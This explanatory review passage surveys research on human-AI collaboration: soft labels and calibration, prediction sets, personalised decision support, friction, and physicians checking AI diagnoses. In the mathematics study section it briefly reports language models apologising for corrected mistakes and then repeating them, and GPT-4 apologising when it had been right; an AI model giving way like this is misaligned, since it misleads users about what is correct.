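Correct interventions can substantially improve newer concept-based models. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), interventions raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, from 81.74% to 87.06%. They fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made less than 3% of the right ones wrong. But the corrections came from existing concept labels, so the result doesn't show how well the model would perform with corrections from an unsure person.

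### What later work has found

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Later research has confirmed that soft labels help, but has also found cheaper ways to get much of the benefit.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels made from votes with majority labels on three tasks: classifying ambiguous photographs, rating the politeness of a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence task from 51.8% to 55.3% but did not significantly change accuracy on the other two. They also brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of human answers, reducing a standard measure of the gap by 32% on average.

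Researchers may not need to turn the votes into soft labels at all. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained models on CIFAR-10H with one vote at a time. Suppose the votes for a picture follow a distribution p and the model predicts q. The average penalty for a randomly chosen vote y is:

E[−log q(y)] = −Σ p(k) log q(k)

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy for the soft label p, so on average the two methods train the model towards the same target. With the full set of votes, they did about equally well, and both clearly beat majority labels. With only five votes per picture, single votes did slightly better, much as training on one person at a time had in 2022. Soft labels also beat label smoothing on calibration, with an error of 0.019 against 0.060. Every training picture here had votes from many people, which suggests that label smoothing did better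 in 2022 partly because so few pictures had human soft labels.

Calibrating a finished model may take even less human effort. A common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A higher T makes the model less confident, and researchers normally choose the T that best fits the majority labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why this goes wrong when people disagree. Suppose that for every picture in a group, 70% of people choose class A and 30% choose class B. The majority label is always A, so fitting T to it pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, when 70% would be right. In an artificial example of this kind, temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% measured against majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% measured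 against labels drawn from the 70–30 split.

On CIFAR-10H, one model had an error of 4.29% measured against individual votes after ordinary temperature scaling. When Tao and colleagues instead chose the temperature using one random vote per picture, the error fell to about 1.5%, the same as with all the votes. One vote per picture is presumably enough because 5,000 pictures are used to set a single number. A version of label smoothing that used no individual votes did nearly as well on this model, but on another it left an error of 2.4%, compared with 0.8% using single votes. For setting the temperature, a two-second vote seems to make a 32-second questionnaire unnecessary.

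These later studies don't solve the problem of the cat and the dog, because they treat the spread of votes as the truth. If everyone is 51% sure of the cat, everyone votes for the cat, and their doubt is lost whether researchers average the votes, sample them or use them one at a time. To find a doubt that everyone shares, researchers still have to ask people how sure they are.

The value of recording disagreement also depends on the task. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much worse models match human answers when researchers calibrate them to hard labels instead of the full range of answers. The average difference in Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.003 for CIFAR-10H pictures and 0.079 for judgments about pairs of sentences. The language figure may be inflated, because on half of those tests the models were right only 50–53% of the time. On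 the other half, the difference was about 0.05, still far larger than for pictures. People mostly agree about what such small pictures show, so experiments on them may understate how much soft labels could help on other tasks.

### Doubts that may not fit a number

All these methods assume that probabilities can capture people's doubt. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that probabilities can't capture some kinds of professional doubt. Sylvie Delacroix is a professor of digital law at King's College London. Her co-authors include Umang Bhatt, who worked on the soft-label and concept-model experiments.

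They accept that a doctor can sensibly give a 70% probability of a bacterial infection, based on symptoms and test results. They contrast this with a patient who comes in often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the notes. More data wouldn't settle these decisions, because the answers depend on how to interpret the situation and what good care requires, and both are open to dispute. Besides the difficulty of calculating a probability, they object that asking for one can direct attention to the wrong question, and that relying on such systems could weaken the doctor's ability to notice these cases.

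In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix and colleagues propose that professional communities decide together how AI systems should express doubt. A system might suggest that a doctor consider the patient's family situation and allow more time to listen, instead of giving a score. In Flynn's 2026 interview of the same title, Delacroix imagined a GP who flags an AI answer as dangerous because it omits key diagnostic tools. The GP then works out with other GPs how such a system should show that an answer is incomplete.

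The soft-label papers came earlier and mainly answer a different objection, that people are bad at judging probabilities. Their best reply is that a hard label is worse, because the annotator's doubt remains but is hidden from everyone who uses the label. Collins, Bhatt and Weller also cite research showing that people can give reliable probabilities when questioned rigorously. Collins and colleagues add that sometimes nobody can be certain, as when part of a bird is hidden, and that forcing a person to claim certainty may do more harm than poor calibration.

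This is a good reply to someone who wants to go back to hard labels, but Delacroix and colleagues would rather have the system use words or prompt another question. The bird experiments are evidence against using words when a model has to calculate with them, since somebody then has to decide what number "probably" stands for. That problem doesn't arise with a prompt that only the doctor reads.

The two kinds of case also differ. A hidden wing has a colour, so it makes sense to give each possible colour a probability. Whether the patient is being abused may also be a matter of fact, and a doctor could give it a probability, but that probability wouldn't settle whether to ask or what to write down. Delacroix and colleagues may well be right about that decision, but they haven't tested whether their group process would help doctors decide better, and the soft-label experiments only tested picture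 classification.

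## Studies of people working with AI systems

The soft-label and bird experiments used people's answers to train or correct a model. Weller also co-wrote four studies in which people could get a model's help with their own task. He and Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, were joint senior authors of the mathematics study. Umang Bhatt worked on all four, and Katherine Collins on three.

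### Mathematicians rate their conversations

Collins, Jiang and colleagues built CheckMate, a platform for studying whole conversations between people and language models (*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Most tests of language models compare a single answer with a stored correct one, so they don't show what happens when a person asks a follow-up question or points out a mistake.

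Each participant chose one of six topics, such as topology or number theory, and received an undergraduate-level theorem to prove. They first stated how confident they were of proving it alone. They could then send a model up to 20 messages, stopping whenever they had enough help or had lost patience. Afterwards they rated every reply from 0 to 6, once for mathematical correctness and once for helpfulness. They did this with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on a different problem each time and without knowing which model was which, and then ranked the three as assistants. The 54 problems drew 25 entries from volunteers, ranging from undergraduates to professors, with 261 interactions in all. (The team stored no identifiers, so some people may have taken part twice.)

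Participants preferred GPT-4 most often. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83), with some exceptions. One reply scored only 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it had the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem the participant could use. Other replies were entirely correct but too long-winded to be much help. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who tested GPT-4 separately for the study, found that it often spelled out needless checks. For example, to show that a matrix was symmetric, it sometimes wrote out both the matrix and its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) and noted that they were identical.

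Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem gave wrong replies full marks for correctness. The ratings therefore measure what people believed, and the correlation of 0.83 between correctness and helpfulness ratings may overstate how closely the two are related, because somebody who misses an error is likely to find the reply both correct and helpful.

Participants with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step. When participants corrected a mistake, the model often apologised and then repeated the mistake until the participants gave up. In one of the expert case studies, GPT-4 began apologising even though it had been right.

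The model scores are now out of date. William Hart, a number theorist on the team, found that GPT-4 often failed at school algebra. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems.

Some proofs are also easier to check now. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A student who can't follow one of these proofs can still rely on the checker, which the participants in 2023 couldn't do. But OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and someone still has to read any proof that comes without code.

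### Several candidate answers instead of one

The mathematics models gave little indication of when their answers were uncertain. A model can show uncertainty with a prediction set, which lists several candidate answers, such as "otter or seal". *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested whether prediction sets help people classify small photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes.

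They built the sets by conformal prediction, which starts from calibration pictures whose correct labels are known. Each possible label y for a picture x gets a score τ(x, y), which can simply be the model's probability for that label. The researchers choose an acceptable error rate, here 10%, and find the threshold that the correct label's score reaches on about 90% of the calibration pictures. The set for a new picture is then:

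Γ(x) = {y : τ(x, y) ≥ threshold}

If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives otter 0.5, seal 0.3 and beaver 0.1, the set contains otter and seal. If new pictures resemble the calibration ones, at least 90% of sets will contain the correct label. The 90% is an average, so it isn't guaranteed for hard pictures.

In the first experiment, 30 people each classified 18 photographs. Half saw the model's single best answer and half saw a prediction set. For six of the photographs, the single answer was wrong but the set contained the right one.

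Sets can also grow too large to be useful. One standard method produced more than 15 labels each for a fifth of CIFAR-100 pictures. The team developed D-CP, which trains the model to hand some pictures over to the person without suggesting any labels, ideally those the person is more likely to get right. D-CP then calibrates on the remaining pictures, which the model is more confident about, so the threshold rises and fewer wrong labels get into the sets. In a test with a simulated expert, handing over a fifth of the pictures cut the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

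The second experiment, with 60 people and 15 photographs, compared ordinary sets with D-CP sets. For 12 of the photographs, both sets contained the right label but the D-CP set was smaller. For the other three, the ordinary set contained only wrong labels and D-CP suggested nothing.

| Help shown | Accuracy | Usefulness, out of 10 | Trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: single answer | 76% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
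| First experiment: prediction set | 76% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Second experiment: prediction set | 67% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Second experiment: D-CP | 76% | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The paper's abstract suggests that prediction sets improve team performance over a single answer, but in the first experiment accuracy was identical. People trusted the model more and found it more useful with prediction sets, and that extra trust could lead to over-reliance.

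The second experiment shows how this might happen. When people saw a set that contained only wrong labels, they chose one of those labels 93% of the time. This happened on three pictures, and D-CP avoided it by showing no set for them, though the researchers had picked those pictures because the ordinary sets failed on them. On the other 12 pictures, accuracy was 88% with D-CP and 81% with ordinary sets, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

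One alternative is to ask the person first, as in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The person proposes a set of answers, and an algorithm combines it with the model's. The method includes safeguards meant to stop the AI from making a good human set worse.

### Learning when to offer help

D-CP needs to know in advance what a person is good at. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, wanted a system that could learn this about a stranger within half an hour. Their tool, Modiste, decides which kind of help to show for each question. If r_A(x) is the probability that this person gets question x wrong with help A, the best choice is:

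π*(x) = the help A with the smallest r_A(x)

Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so Modiste estimates them as it goes:

1. It sets every estimate to 0.5, since it has no data on the person.
2. It takes a question and selects a kind of help, which may be none.
3. The person answers, and Modiste records 0 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong one. It also tells them whether they were right, and whether the help was.
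4. It updates its estimates. One version looks up the most similar earlier questions and averages the person's errors on them. Another assumes that the chance of error is a linear function of the question's features.
5. For the next question, it selects the help with the lowest estimated error, after an adjustment that encourages it to explore. It then repeats the process from step 3.

For example, suppose someone has got one of five similar algebra questions wrong when working alone and three of five wrong after seeing a language model's answer. The estimated error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so Modiste will usually hide the model's answer on the next algebra question. With so few questions, a couple of lucky guesses could reverse that choice, so Modiste has to keep trying both options.

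The team tried Modiste on 80 people recruited online. Thirty of them classified 100 animal pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of how other people had labelled the picture. The researchers had corrupted some of the pictures so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. The version of Modiste that looks up similar questions led to fewer errors than any single kind of help. It also beat a policy based on what had worked for most people in a pilot study. Each group had only five people, but the differences were statistically significant.

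The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early GPT-3.5 model. Modiste's users did better than people working alone, but no better than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants were better off seeing the model's answers, except in mathematics, where Modiste often learned not to show them to the stronger participants.

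So personalised help is useful when the help is uneven, as it was by design in the picture task. If a model beats almost every user on every topic, Modiste has little to learn except to show the model's answer every time. The method also needs the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct. The slides for Bhatt's talk *Trustworthy Machine Learning* list user studies of selective access with football referees, city inspectors and cardiologists. These would be more realistic tests than studies of online volunteers sorting animals.

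### Making help slightly harder to get

Modiste can hide the model's answer completely. A gentler option is friction, a small obstacle that makes people think before they ask for help. Weller and eight co-authors studied this in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used the same four subjects and 100 participants.

Everyone first took a quiz of five questions per subject. They then answered 60 questions, and could press a button to see the model's answer to each one. People in the friction group who had outscored the model on a subject had to press a second button to confirm that they wanted to see its answer. The second button also showed how many questions out of ten the model got right and how many they would probably get right themselves.

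The friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to get the second button. After reading that the model was worse than they were at mathematics, they may have concluded that it was bad at everything. They did give lower estimates of its accuracy in all four subjects. A warning meant to prevent over-reliance in one subject may therefore have discouraged people from using good help in another.

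The quiz was also a crude measure. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least four out of five, and would then appear better than a model that gets 70%. Because the researchers recorded only final answers, they couldn't tell whether a click had changed anyone's mind. Some participants clicked out of curiosity or to double-check. The study therefore shows that friction reduces use of the model, but not that it reduces over-reliance.

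### Whether people and AI do better together

These studies mainly compare people who had different kinds of help. Complementarity is harder to establish, because it requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 370 results. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better. MIT Sloan reports that combinations also did relatively well at creating content and worse at making decisions.

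The results vary a lot around the average, and the experiments predate most of today's models. But the pattern is a bad sign for human-AI teams in fields where AI has since become better than people.

Medical diagnosis may be one of these. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The system and human physicians both worked through simulated cases step by step. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

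An article on a South Korean news site, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), reports the objection that these physicians were generalists, while specialists or whole teams would normally handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital.

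The comparison also says nothing directly about how a physician would do with MAI-DxO, since nobody in it worked as a pair. But the size of the gap matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the physicians' mistakes on the hard cases are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 cases:

- the AI alone is right in 0.83 × 0.64 × 100 ≈ 53
- the physician alone is right in 0.17 × 0.36 × 100 ≈ 6
- both are wrong in 0.17 × 0.64 × 100 ≈ 11

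A physician who always knew which diagnosis to believe would raise the score from 83 to 89. But they should defer to the AI in almost nine cases for every one in which they should overrule it. If they judge this badly, the pair will do worse than the AI alone. In practice the best achievable score is probably below 89, since a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for the physician too.

This differs from the case of the doctor and program that scored 80 and 85, where the two had about equal amounts to offer. When the gap is large, a person and an AI system can still complement each other, but the person can add less accuracy and mistaken corrections are more harmful, as when unsure annotators turned a bird classifier's right answers into wrong ones.

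### What the person may still contribute

Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they think AI can't take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. Weller also holds that a person must answer for what a tool does.

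A correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a frail patient would rather have an operation or a few quiet months at home. The studies described here can't measure what people contribute when the goal is still undecided, because the researchers fixed the goals in advance, such as naming an animal, proving a theorem or finding a disease. Results for creating content may have been better in the meta-analysis because people have more say in what counts as good content, but this is speculation.

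People's ability to check AI output is easier to test, and the results are discouraging. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher. In a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, physicians had 20 hours of AI training beforehand, but those who saw error-prone AI advice scored only 76%, against 90% in the control group.

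By a rough calculation, such checking might add little. If a reviewer caught 15.8% of MAI-DxO's 17 errors in 100 hard cases, they would correct fewer than three diagnoses, even if they replaced every error they caught with the right answer. Wrongly overruling three of its 83 correct diagnoses would cancel the benefit. The numbers come from different tasks, and experienced specialists may well catch more errors. But Ashoo, a physician, points out that thorough checking can mean reading the studies and reaching one's own conclusion, in which case the AI has saved little work.

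Making doctors accountable could even discourage them from using their judgment. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling the AI has a reason to defer to it even when they think it is wrong.

Checking also depends on skills that people may lose if they rarely use them. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) covers a conference where Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised this worry. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the same event, recalled fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology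 can handle many of those complications. His example is less reassuring about human checking than about patients, since the problem went away when the old skill stopped being necessary.
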